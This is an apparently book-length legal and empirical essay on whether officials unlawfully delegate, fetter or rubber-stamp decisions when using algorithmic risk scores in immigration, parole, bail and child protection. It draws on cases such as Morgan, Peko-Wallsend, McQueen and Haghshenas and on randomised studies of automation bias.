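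The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about it through freedom-of-information requests. In *Automating the hostile environment*, the group reports that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change their minds after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one. Both features make acceptance the easier choice, and an official who accepts by mistake has less time to notice.

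According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office told the Information Commissioner that it sets no targets for accepting recommendations and encourages staff to reject those they consider inappropriate. It said that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because someone must still enter it in the main casework system, and that IPIC makes no recommendations on whether to grant an application or immigration bail. The Commissioner accepted this account, but he was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents, not whether it used the tool lawfully. But Privacy International says the training materials refer to recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and cases under the scheme for EU citizens who settled in Britain before Brexit.

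Under *British Oxygen*, requiring officials to give a reason when they reject a recommendation would probably not fetter their discretion. A department with a vast number of similar cases may have precise rules for choosing which to take up first, and an official who can reject a recommendation by typing a sentence has not refused to listen. The written reasons could even help the department find faulty rules, though it would learn more if it also asked for reasons in a sample of acceptances.

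A better complaint is that the migrant has no chance to say anything. British Oxygen could argue against the £25 limit because the Board had described it in a letter. Privacy International found that migrants aren't told that IPIC exists or how it uses their data. A person who has never heard of a rule can hardly say anything new about it, and the official may have only the record the software used to make its recommendation.

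In August 2025 the group took its objections to the data-protection side of the Commissioner's office. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes "design nudges" that encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. In *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) says the tool was still opaque in October 2026.

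### The case for tying officials' hands

An official's discretion often fails to protect the prisoner. If two parole officers have similar caseloads and one recommends release in 60 cases out of 100 while the other does so in 30, a prisoner's release may depend on which officer gets his case. A hunch is harder for him to challenge than a published threshold, and an officer who distrusts people from the prisoner's neighbourhood never has to say so. A fixed rule gives the same answer to people with the same recorded facts, lets them know what to expect, and makes it possible to test whether the answer is any good.

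Public bodies adopted structured scores partly for these reasons. ICE's tool came out of a 2009 study, the Schriro Report. Koulish (2018) explains in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* that similar tools had reduced pretrial detention in the criminal courts. The Obama administration wanted ICE to detain only people who needed to be detained. According to Koulish and Evans (2022), ICE's tool was meant to curb detention by tying it to danger and flight risk. Hausman adds that algorithms may predict reoffending and missed hearings better than people do, and that American decision-makers often set a high bond for people with low scores, particularly if the defendant is Black.

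New York's figures from before the change support this argument. More than half of the people whom the tool rated low risk for both danger and flight (465 of 874) stayed in detention without bond. Across ICE, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Low-risk people stayed locked up in those years because of officers' discretion, and many more people would probably have gone home if the original tool's recommendations had been binding.

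This is a good argument for rules, but a weaker one for putting them in software settings. Managers who can use a setting to make reluctant officers release people can also use it to make them detain people. In June 2017 ICE used its control of the tool to increase detention, without publishing a rule or taking comments. The new version did not make detention follow risk more closely, since even the lowest possible score could no longer produce a recommendation to release. If ICE had instead announced that it would detain everyone it lawfully could, people would at least have had a clear policy to challenge.

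*British Oxygen* keeps much of the benefit of rules. Officials can decide ordinary cases by the threshold, and anyone who wants a different result must point to something the rule does not cover. But exceptions let some inconsistency back in, and a prisoner with a good lawyer will find something new to say more often than one without. These drawbacks seem acceptable for decisions about liberty, because a man whose stroke has made him harmless loses far more through a rigid threshold than a company that misses a grant.

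### When a score guides and when it binds

As with delegation, a high rate of agreement between officials and a score proves little by itself. Better evidence comes from cases where the recommendation changes but the people being assessed do not. An official who treats a score as evidence should change her decisions when it gives her new information about a person. Deleting "release" from the menu of recommendations gave ICE's officers no new information about anyone, but releases still fell by about half.

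Some of that fall may reflect the altered flight-risk scores, and some officers may have taken the new menu as a signal of what their managers wanted. Such an unspoken order would limit their discretion just as much. But the other half of the releases continued, so even this tool did not bind everyone. Hellerstein used a rougher version of the same test when he asked what besides a new policy could explain the sudden fall in New York.

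Talbert proposes a legal test for when a federal agency should consider treating its software as a rule and asking for public comment. Officials must be required to use the software in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests; the software must restrict the lawful lines of reasoning open to them across many cases; and its output must form part of the official record that courts review. Minor changes that don't materially affect results would be exempt. ICE's tool fits the first two conditions well, and he considers it a clearer example than eCAT because ICE removed an outcome altogether.

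The condition about the record is harder to justify. It addresses Talbert's main worry, that courts see only the reasoning the software allowed. But Congress has barred courts from reviewing ICE's individual discretionary decisions to detain, so many detainees get no such review. A setting binds these detainees just as tightly, and they need public notice of it more.

No reform of that kind would settle the parole case in England, where a court would look at how the board treated prisoners above its threshold. If the board had refused all 200 prisoners who scored 50% or more last year, that would raise suspicion, but perhaps none of them had a good argument for release. The refusal letters would be better evidence. If the man with the stroke mentioned it in his application and the board gave only his score in its letter, it treated the 50% threshold as a fixed rule. If the board explained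 why he could still arrange violence from a wheelchair, it considered his argument, even though it refused to release him.

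## Rubber-stamping: how much thought the official must give

A parole board that has the power to decide and is free to depart from the risk score can still act unlawfully by rubber-stamping, which means approving a recommendation without considering the case. Rubber-stamping differs from delegation, where someone else makes the decision, and from fettering, where the board has made it in advance. If the man who had a stroke writes to a board that rubber-stamps, nobody opens his letter, even though it might have persuaded the board to release him.

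The officer in the invented parole case didn't rubber-stamp the score, since she had looked into the case before the score led her to change her mind. She may have given it too much weight, but that is a different fault from not looking at the evidence. The board is more open to the charge of rubber-stamping, because it never met the prisoner and worked from the officer's report.

### The one who decides must hear

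The leading American case is *Morgan v. United States* (1936). In June 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture lowered the maximum fees that market agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies sued, alleging that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or their arguments, and that he knew only what his staff had told him. The Supreme Court held that if this was true, the order was void, because Congress had required a "full hearing".

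Chief Justice Hughes distinguished this fault from delegation. If the Secretary had assigned the whole matter to his assistant, who then heard the case and made the order, the only question would have been whether he could delegate it. But the assistant heard the oral argument and left responsibility for the order to the Secretary, who had allegedly heard nothing. "The one who decides must hear," Hughes wrote, though hearing could include reading. An examiner could take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, as long as the person making the findings then considered and appraised the evidence supporting them.

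By this standard, a board may use a score to help sift a file, but not as a substitute for reading the evidence, because then no member would have appraised it. The ruling is only a guide for state parole boards, however, because it concerned a federal statute that required something close to a trial.

In his order, the Secretary stated that he had carefully considered the entire record. Hughes refused to treat this as conclusive, because an official could then satisfy the statute just by saying he had done so. He sent the case back so that the agencies could try to prove what had happened.

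### Why the official need not answer

The Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record from time to time, taken the agencies' written arguments home to read, and discussed the proposed findings with his staff. The record contained about 10,000 pages of oral evidence and more than 1,000 pages of statistical exhibits, all collected before he took office. He described the order as his own independent reaction to the findings. When the case returned in 1938, the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough, so an official who relies heavily on summaries can still "hear" a case. The Court struck down the order because the officials who had argued the government's side also drafted the 180 findings, and the agencies had no chance to answer them before the order came out.

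The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court for a fourth time in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), when more than half a million dollars in fees depended on a new order. The agencies had again questioned the Secretary in court about how he studied the record and consulted his subordinates. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this questioning should never have been allowed. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how closely she read the papers, and he thought officials who decide cases in a similar way deserved the same respect.

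The 1941 rule also has a practical justification. Without it, anyone who lost a case could call the official as a witness, and an official who decides thousands of cases a year would either spend her time in court or remember nothing useful. But the 1941 rule makes the 1936 rule hard to enforce. A prisoner who suspects that no one read his letter does not have to accept the board's statement that it considered everything, but he usually cannot question the people who know whether it is true.

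The Supreme Court later allowed exceptions. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), it said that a court may question officials who made no formal findings at the time. If they did make findings, the court needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before it can question them. The prisoner may need the officials' testimony to make that showing.

### When the summary leaves something out

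Australian courts have often avoided asking what an official was thinking by looking at the material he was given. *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986) concerned land in the Northern Territory that a commissioner had recommended granting to an Aboriginal land trust. A mining company had an interest in a uranium deposit there. The commissioner misunderstood where the deposit lay and so underestimated how much the grant would harm the company. The company wrote to the government to correct him, but the department's briefing for the minister who finally decided did not mention the correction.

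The High Court of Australia held that the minister's decision was invalid. The statute required him to consider the harm to people in the company's position, so he had to consider the most accurate information available to him, and the correction was in his own department's files. Nobody had to prove that he was lazy or dishonest. *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making* (Boughey, 2024) summarises the principle that ministers may rely on their departments' summaries if these are accurate and include all the material facts.

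An omission in the design of a risk tool can invalidate a decision made long afterwards, even if the official acts in good faith. Suppose an Australian statute required a parole board to consider mental illness, and a psychiatrist's report was in the prisoner's file. If the board read only a page generated by a tool that, like the Dutch OxRec, had no field for mental illness, it would not have considered what the statute required. If it then refused parole, the refusal would be open to challenge.

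*Peko-Wallsend* would help the prisoner less if the board knew about his illness and the model merely gave it the wrong weight, because the board would then have considered the right subject, though with bad information. The case also applies only to an omitted fact that is significant and that the official was bound to consider.

### Seven hundred pages in 43 minutes

In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the evidence that a minister had not considered two cases was how quickly he decided them. On the afternoon of 14 December 2016, a court set aside his decisions to cancel the visas of two men with long criminal records and ordered their release from immigration detention. One had lived in Australia for 25 years and the other for more than 41. That evening the minister's office received about 700 pages of material on them, and by 8.25 pm he had cancelled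 both visas again.

According to Donnelly (2018), in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*, the minister had about 43 minutes to decide whether two men should keep their visas. To read everything in that time, he would have had to read 16 pages a minute, with no time left to think about either man. The Full Court of the Federal Court held that he had not had time for the "active intellectual process" that the power required, and set aside both decisions. The court stressed that it was judging his process, not whether the men deserved to keep their visas.

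Donnelly agrees with that result but finds the rest of the judgment inconsistent. The court held that the minister did not properly consider the cases, yet it rejected other complaints partly by finding that he had considered particular points, including the material from Carrascalao's lawyers. Donnelly argues that nobody could know this, given how little time the minister had. The court's approach can be partly defended, because the minister may have had time to read a short letter even if he could not read 370 pages, and Carrascalao had to prove that he had ignored it. But Donnelly's objection is a good reason to distrust the minister's written reasons as evidence of what he read, because he dealt with those reasons in the same 43 minutes.

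The phrase "proper, genuine and realistic consideration" comes from an earlier Australian case, *Khan* (1987), in which the judge also required the official to be ready to depart from policy in a proper case. Judges could easily use the phrase as an excuse to quash decisions they dislike by calling the thinking behind them inadequate. The High Court of Australia's decision in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024) guards against this. Under the power at issue there, the decision-maker must read, identify, understand and evaluate what the person has submitted, but may then decide how much weight to give it.

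The Australian government cancelled the visa of Joseph McQueen, an American, after his conviction for drug offences. He asked the minister to restore it. The department sent the minister a 13-page summary, 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing, and 213 pages of McQueen's own material, including letters from his partner and children. The minister signed the refusal about 30 hours later without writing any comments on the papers. Boughey recounts that the minister sent back his decision as a photograph of the signed page on somebody's lap, with a steering wheel in view.

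The trial judge rejected the argument that the minister had rubber-stamped the department's recommendation, but found that he had read only the summary and the draft reasons. The minister adopted those reasons as his own, including a statement that he had considered McQueen's documents, but the courts did not believe that statement. Two of the courts held that he had to read the documents himself, because a handwritten plea may persuade someone when a summary of it would not.

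The High Court reversed the lower courts. According to its summary of the ruling (High Court of Australia, 2024), a minister may read only a summary if the material is suitable for summarising and the summary is accurate and fully covers the essential content. McQueen proved that the minister had not read his letters, but he lost because the summary was adequate.

A risk score alone would not meet that condition. "High risk, 52%" leaves out what a prisoner wrote to the board, so a board that reads only the score has not read a summary of his case. A page of software output that also sets out his arguments might qualify, if it is accurate and complete.

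Even then, the reasoning in *McQueen* applies less well to a supplier's software than to a civil servant's briefing. The court relied on the idea that a department's collective knowledge counts as the minister's own. Boughey points out that this assumes expert and impartial public servants, and cites official inquiries that found some had become too eager to please ministers. A supplier's engineers don't belong to the department. If only they know that a tool leaves out mental illness, it is hard to treat their knowledge as the minister's, whether to defend his decision or to attack it.

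### Visa refusals prepared with Chinook

Canada's Federal Court has focused on the officer's reasons. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a tool called Chinook that displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet, so officers can work through them faster. It doesn't give applicants a risk score, but it can show officers warning indicators and flagged words. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports an efficiency gain of 18% to 30% in a sample study from December 2020. The department attributed this to fewer system delays and a shorter review time for each application.

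In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant refused a work permit argued that artificial intelligence had made the decision through Chinook. Justice Henry Brown found that a visa officer had made it. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, although IRCC maintains that its analytics and automation systems operate separately from Chinook. In his view, the court had to decide whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable, and the software was irrelevant to both questions. *Aye Aye to AI*, a note on the case by the law firm Fasken, treats the ruling as approval for artificial intelligence in administrative decisions. That is a generous reading, since Brown did not examine whether the software works.

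The same approach can help an applicant whose officer read too little. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* describes a later study-permit case in which Justice Sébastien Grammond ruled that an officer had not adequately considered the applicant's study plan. The applicant had explained her change of career in some detail, and the officer's reasons did not meaningfully respond. Grammond noted that the officer had used a version of Chinook but did not find that it had necessarily caused the mistake. The article concludes that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application.

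An applicant can win on these grounds without mentioning software. In *Vargas Villanueva v Canada*, Justice Grammond (2023) set aside a refusal because the record did not show why the officer thought a student's proof of funds was fraudulent, and because the officer had not genuinely considered her explanations.

This method avoids the American difficulty, because the applicant can point to what is missing from the reasons without asking what the officer was thinking. It works badly when the reasons look adequate but nobody considered the case. It also doesn't reveal what happened at earlier steps. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, a review by immigration lawyers, argues that a tool's sorting of applications is part of the final decision and that nobody outside the department knows how the sorting is done. *Fair process* (2025), a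 thesis on Canadian immigration decisions, goes further, arguing that failures to understand the process are weakening judicial review of fairness and reasonableness.

*Peko-Wallsend* supports the lawyers on one point. If the spreadsheet left out the study plan and the officer looked at nothing else, that would explain why the officer's reasons did not mention the plan. The applicant in Grammond's case did not need that explanation, but an applicant whose officer wrote a vague sentence about "the study plan provided" might need it.

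### What the records can prove

In *Carrascalao*, time stamps showed that the minister had at most forty-three minutes to spend on 700 pages, so they could prove that he had not read them all. In *McQueen*, the interval was thirty hours, which proved very little because the minister was travelling and had other work to do. A long interval never shows that an official read a file, since she can open it and then do something else. A short one can also mislead if she studied a paper copy the day before. The interval matters most when it is too short for the reading that the law required and nothing suggests that the official did any of it earlier.

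An access log, which records the documents an official opened and when, gives more detail. If the prisoner's letter about his stroke existed only in the parole software and no board member opened it, the board can hardly claim to have considered it, unless someone gave them an accurate summary. But a log showing that a member had the letter open for five minutes does not prove that she read it. The log also would not record a colleague telling her what the letter said.

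How often an official overrides the tool proves as little here as in a delegation case, unless the tool has made a mistake that anyone reading the file would have noticed. Suppose a software fault attributes somebody else's convictions to 20 prisoners, and the official follows the score in all 20 cases. She could miss one such error through bad luck, but missing all 20 suggests that she wasn't comparing the scores with the files.

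Identical wording across decisions is weak evidence by itself that an official gave them too little thought. An agency that refuses hundreds of applications on the same ground has good reason to use the same paragraph, and Australian law lets a minister adopt reasons that his department drafted if they are in fact his own. A standard paragraph counts against the official when it doesn't fit the case, for example if he criticises a prisoner for having no housing when the prisoner's sister has offered him a room. Detailed reasons, meanwhile, are becoming less reliable as evidence that someone considered the details, because software can draft reasons that mention the sister's offer even if no official has read about it.

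The public body usually holds these records, or the supplier does if it hosts the software. The prisoner has only his own letter and the refusal. In Australia he may be able to get further evidence or rely on its absence. *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection*, another visa case, mentions asking the court to issue subpoenas, or to draw inferences from a minister's failure to give evidence about how he considered the decision. American courts normally review a federal agency's decision on the record the agency compiled, so an access log may never reach the judge, even though reading one does not require an inquiry into the official's thinking.

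In Canada, *Ocran v Canada* (2022), the first judgment to name Chinook, was expected to test whether the records IRCC gives the court are complete when officers have used the tool. IRCC's *CIMM* (2022), an earlier committee briefing, explains that the court dismissed the challenge without ruling on this point because the parties did not directly dispute it. The department also told the committee that it kept no global statistics on indicators and word flags, but that any applied to a person would appear in their case notes. A second *CIMM* briefing (2022) adds that the notes show "N/A" if there were none. An applicant can therefore find out whether Chinook flagged her, but not how often officers refuse the people it flags. *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026) reports that immigration lawyers have since set up their own organisation to monitor the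 department's tools.

A public body has its own reasons to keep such records. If a prisoner claims that a board member never opened his letter, an access log may be the only evidence that she did. A body that deletes its logs before the time limit for a legal challenge expires destroys evidence that either of them might need.

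## How officials respond to scores in practice

An access log can show that a parole board member opened the prisoner's letter, but not whether the risk score changed her decision. The law on delegation, fettering and rubber-stamping assumes that an official can weigh a score against everything else she knows. Researchers have tested that assumption by recording officials at work, by withholding scores in randomly chosen cases, and by studying a tool that displayed wrong numbers. Much of this work comes from American child-protection agencies and criminal courts.

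An official can trust a score too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide it into errors of commission, which are acting on a mistaken recommendation despite contrary information, and errors of omission, which are missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Under-reliance is disregarding a score that would have improved the decision. Officials may also follow scores more readily for some people than for others, for instance when a score fits a stereotype. Researchers call this selective adherence.

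### Caseworkers who kept to their first view

In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports. The county had randomly given some teams access to a tool that rates a child's risk of being removed from home within two years on a scale of 1 to 20. A score of 20 meant a 35% chance of removal, and any score below 9 meant less than 5%. The tool used past records and nothing from the new report. The county told teams to look at the score only after discussing the case and reaching a first assessment.

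When the score agreed with their own assessment, the caseworkers accepted it. They dismissed scores in the middle of the scale as uninformative; one caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their assessment, they usually discounted it, reasoning that the tool gave too much weight to old history or to a single factor such as alcohol, or that it lacked information about the family's present circumstances. One team declined to investigate a child with a score of 19 because the worrying entries were old and the agency had already looked into them.

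Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider some cuts that might have been scratches. In the other, a score of 20 left a caseworker uneasy about closing a report of sexual abuse, and the team passed the new concerns to colleagues who were already dealing with the family.

The caseworkers' objections were often sound, since the tool did ignore the current allegation. But in the transcripts, no one criticised a score that agreed with the team, even though it came from the same incomplete data. Some caseworkers admitted they had not read the training materials, and some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. The study can't show whether the caseworkers or the scores were right more often. It covers one county soon after the county began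 using the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

### Trials in which the score changed decisions

A similar tool had a larger effect in another Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, the county let its teams see scores for a random selection of families and hid them for the rest. Each team read the new allegation aloud, could then open the score if it was available, and deliberated until its members agreed. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used hospital records to follow the 4,681 children involved. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, even though teams with and without access investigated about the same share of families. A combined index of six hospital measures associated with maltreatment also improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which only just meets the usual 5% test of statistical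 significance (p = 0.046).

The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, whatever their scores, rather than by investigating more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on whether the new allegation pointed to a change. The teams' discussion notes fit this explanation, and the gains were largest in complicated cases. If this explanation is right, counting how often officials follow a score can miss most of its influence.

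Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams using the score did better than automated decisions based on the score alone would have. The county never automated these decisions, so the comparison depends on modelling.

Officials in Northampton County seem to have followed the score more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors received a score with the usual case records. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster placements, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Access to the score also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

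In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026), Haim and Vaithianathan study a western American county where a technical limitation let teams see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. This design is weaker than a randomised trial. The two kinds of meeting handled somewhat different cases, and the researchers could not tell them apart in the period before the tool arrived. Using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, they found small effects on low-risk cases, and these effects faded over time. Their results conflict on whether the tool led teams to investigate fewer low-risk children or more. Rhema Vaithianathan also helped develop the tool that Grimon and Mills tested. The two randomised trials are better evidence that a score can improve decisions while officials keep the final say.

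### When the screen shows the wrong score

Comparing responses to correct and faulty scores tests automation bias more directly. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports to investigate. It displayed a score from 1 to 20, but some database queries wrongly returned zeros, which made some scores too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones.

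When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose recalculated score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They could not see the recalculated score, so they must have noticed the danger from the call or from the family's records, which they could still open. This is good evidence that they were not simply following the displayed score.

It is less clear how well the hotline workers corrected the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later analysis of 10,946 reports from after the tool's introduction, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) point out that the fault did not occur at random. Children with understated scores may have been in more obvious danger than other children with the same recalculated score. Social workers accepted more of these families for services after investigating them, which suggests that the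 hotline workers had often been right to override the low score.

The results for overstated scores are less reassuring. When the tool scored a child's risk of removal at 18 or more, it flagged the case, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 66% of flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they resisted some of the errors. But Fogliato and colleagues found signs that a mistaken flag still made an investigation more likely, and that these investigations led to services less often than in similar cases. With only 41 mistaken flags, they could not establish automation bias. If the effect is real, it may also have come from the approval rule, because a worker who doubted the flag still had to persuade her supervisor.

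These workers could check the underlying records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed, advantages that other officials may lack. A study of the same county, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than senior workers' did, but it found no evidence that experience helped anyone compensate for the score's errors. The officer in the invented parole case can check the 52% against her interview with the prisoner and her conversation with his sister. The board has less to check it against, because the conclusion in her report already takes the score into account.

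### Following a score for protection

An official may follow a tool's recommendation because it protects her from blame. Judges setting bail in Kentucky already saw risk scores before June 2011, when they also began to receive explicit recommendations for defendants who scored below a cut-off. This let Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. Judges had no new information about the defendant, but they could now point to an official recommendation if he committed another offence. Albright finds the results consistent with judges being influenced by this protection from blame, though they do not prove why the judges acted as they did.

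Elections offer another test of how judges respond to scores, because they change how much a judge has to fear from a mistake but not what the score means. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

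Both studies support the idea that officials consider who will take the blame, as discussed earlier in connection with Elish's work on moral crumple zones. The Kentucky study adds that a tool can also encourage release, if it recommends release clearly enough for a judge to cite the recommendation when the decision is later criticised. Teaching officials about a tool's error rate would do little to change this behaviour, since they may already understand the tool well. An agency that wants officers to override bad scores would have to support them when a reasonable override turns out badly.

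### Whether overriding is a mistake

A judge who rejects a score has relied on it too little only if following it would have been better. This is hard to establish in bail cases because when a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether he would have offended if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) examines how well judges in one American city did when they overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could compare judges who released defendants at different rates. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. For most of these judges, the freedom to override was a poor safeguard against the algorithm's mistakes.

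But officials can have good reasons to override an accurate prediction. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores when they sentenced people for non-violent felonies. A score below a cut-off produced a recommendation for diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just above and just below the cut-off, who differed little except in the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of all offenders recommended for diversion received it, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

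In the published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, particularly by being lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because young people reoffend more. Judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they regard them as less blameworthy. The 2019 draft estimated that full compliance with the recommendations would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with the 4-point rise that followed the tool's introduction.

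Calling those judges under-reliant on the score assumes that sentencing is only about preventing crime. If a statute requires a parole board to decide only whether a prisoner is dangerous, the board can less easily justify departing from a score by citing other purposes. Even then, it may have information the model lacks, such as that a stroke has left the prisoner unable to walk.

### When reliance depends on the person

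Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, however, Black defendants' sentences rose relative to those of white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score.

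De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a similar finding from Albright's earlier study of bail in Kentucky. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the tool more often. The second pattern can widen a racial gap across the state even if every judge treats Black and white defendants identically.

The research in child protection is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers responded to scores differently according to a child's race. With the tool in use, workers investigated 62% of the reports involving Black children and 53% of the others, a gap of 9 percentage points. Choosing the same number of cases by score alone would have meant investigating 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. The gap had been 9 points before the tool arrived, so the workers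 kept the tool from widening it but did not narrow it. Grimon and Mills found that teams with access to the score investigated fewer Black children with low scores, but Black children made up only about 4% of their sample.

An average can hide selective adherence. Suppose a judge follows 90% of high scores for Black defendants and 60% for white defendants. If she sees equal numbers of high scores in each group, her overall rate is 75%. A colleague who follows 75% of high scores in both groups has the same overall rate, so a public body that publishes only the average would report the same figure for both judges. Separate rates for each group would show the difference, but the body would still have to check whether differences in the defendants' files justified it.

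### What an agreement rate leaves out

Even a separate agreement rate for each group does not show how often the score changed a decision, because officials would have reached some of the same answers without it. Suppose officials match the score in 78 of 100 cases, which is the agreement rate for the Dutch probation service. If they would have matched it in 70 cases anyway, the score changed 8 of the 30 decisions that would otherwise have differed from it, or 27%. If they would have matched it in only 50, the score changed 28 of the 50 decisions that would otherwise have differed, or 56%.

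The calculation takes the observed rate at which officials agree with the score, subtracts the baseline rate at which they would agree without seeing it, and divides the result by the share of cases in which they would have disagreed without seeing it. A public body can estimate the baseline by withholding the score from officials in a random selection of cases.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judicial decisions. A judge had to choose between releasing an arrested person on a signed promise to return and requiring a cash deposit. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, used age and criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new offence and a new violent offence, and a formula turned these ratings into a recommendation. A court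 employee numbered the cases as they came in, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the assessment, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the interim results.

| The tool's recommendation | Judge required cash, assessment withheld | Judge required cash, assessment shown |
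|---|---|---|
| Release without cash | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge's decision matched the assessment's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen the assessment and in 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing it therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, about 19% of the 30.1 points in which the judge would otherwise have disagreed. The 75.5% figure alone overstates the tool's influence, since the judge would have agreed in most of those cases anyway. The share of people facing cash bail hides that influence, because the judge required cash more often when the tool recommended it and less often when it did not, leaving the overall share almost unchanged.

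Given the trial's margin of error, the true rise could be from about 2 to 10 points. Grimon and Mills also note that the trial evaluated only one judge. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a later Utah trial of the same tool to try to improve the tool.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a Dane County judge moved towards the tool's recommendations but made wrong decisions just as often. They also found that the tool alone tended to do worse than the judge because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended. Angelova and colleagues found that the tool in the city they studied did better than most judges. A public body therefore can't tell whether more agreement with a tool makes decisions better or worse until it has tested its own tool with its own officials.

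### Recording a judgement before the score appears

The calculation also assumes that nobody moved away from the score. Suppose again that officials would have matched it in 70 of 100 cases without seeing it. If seeing the score moves officials toward it in 12 cases and away from it in 4, they still match it in 78 cases, but the score has changed 16 decisions, not 8. An official might well move away from a score, for example if she overcorrects because she thinks the tool gives old convictions too much weight.

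A prisoner who wants to argue that the supplier or the agency in effect decided his case would need to know whether the score changed his result. Withholding scores at random cannot show this, because it measures only the net effect across many cases. Finding out requires the officer to record her own judgement before she sees the score.

In the invented case, she would have entered "medium" before seeing the score of 52%, and then changed it to "high". The two entries would show the board that its adviser had first reached a different view from the same interview and file, and a court could ask what, apart from the score, explained the change. They would not prove that she acted unlawfully, because the score may have given her a good reason to change her mind. On the Dutch screen, where the score appears directly above the field for her judgement, only the final "high" would be recorded.

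Recording a judgement before seeing the score may not improve the decision. Fogliato and colleagues report mixed results from experiments in which people gave their view before seeing a recommendation. The teams in Douglas County formed a view first and then mostly defended it. The teams that Grimon and Mills studied saw the score before they deliberated, and fewer children went to hospital with injuries. The two counties differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the order mattered. But an officer who has recorded "medium" may look for reasons to keep it, especially if her agency requires her to explain every change.

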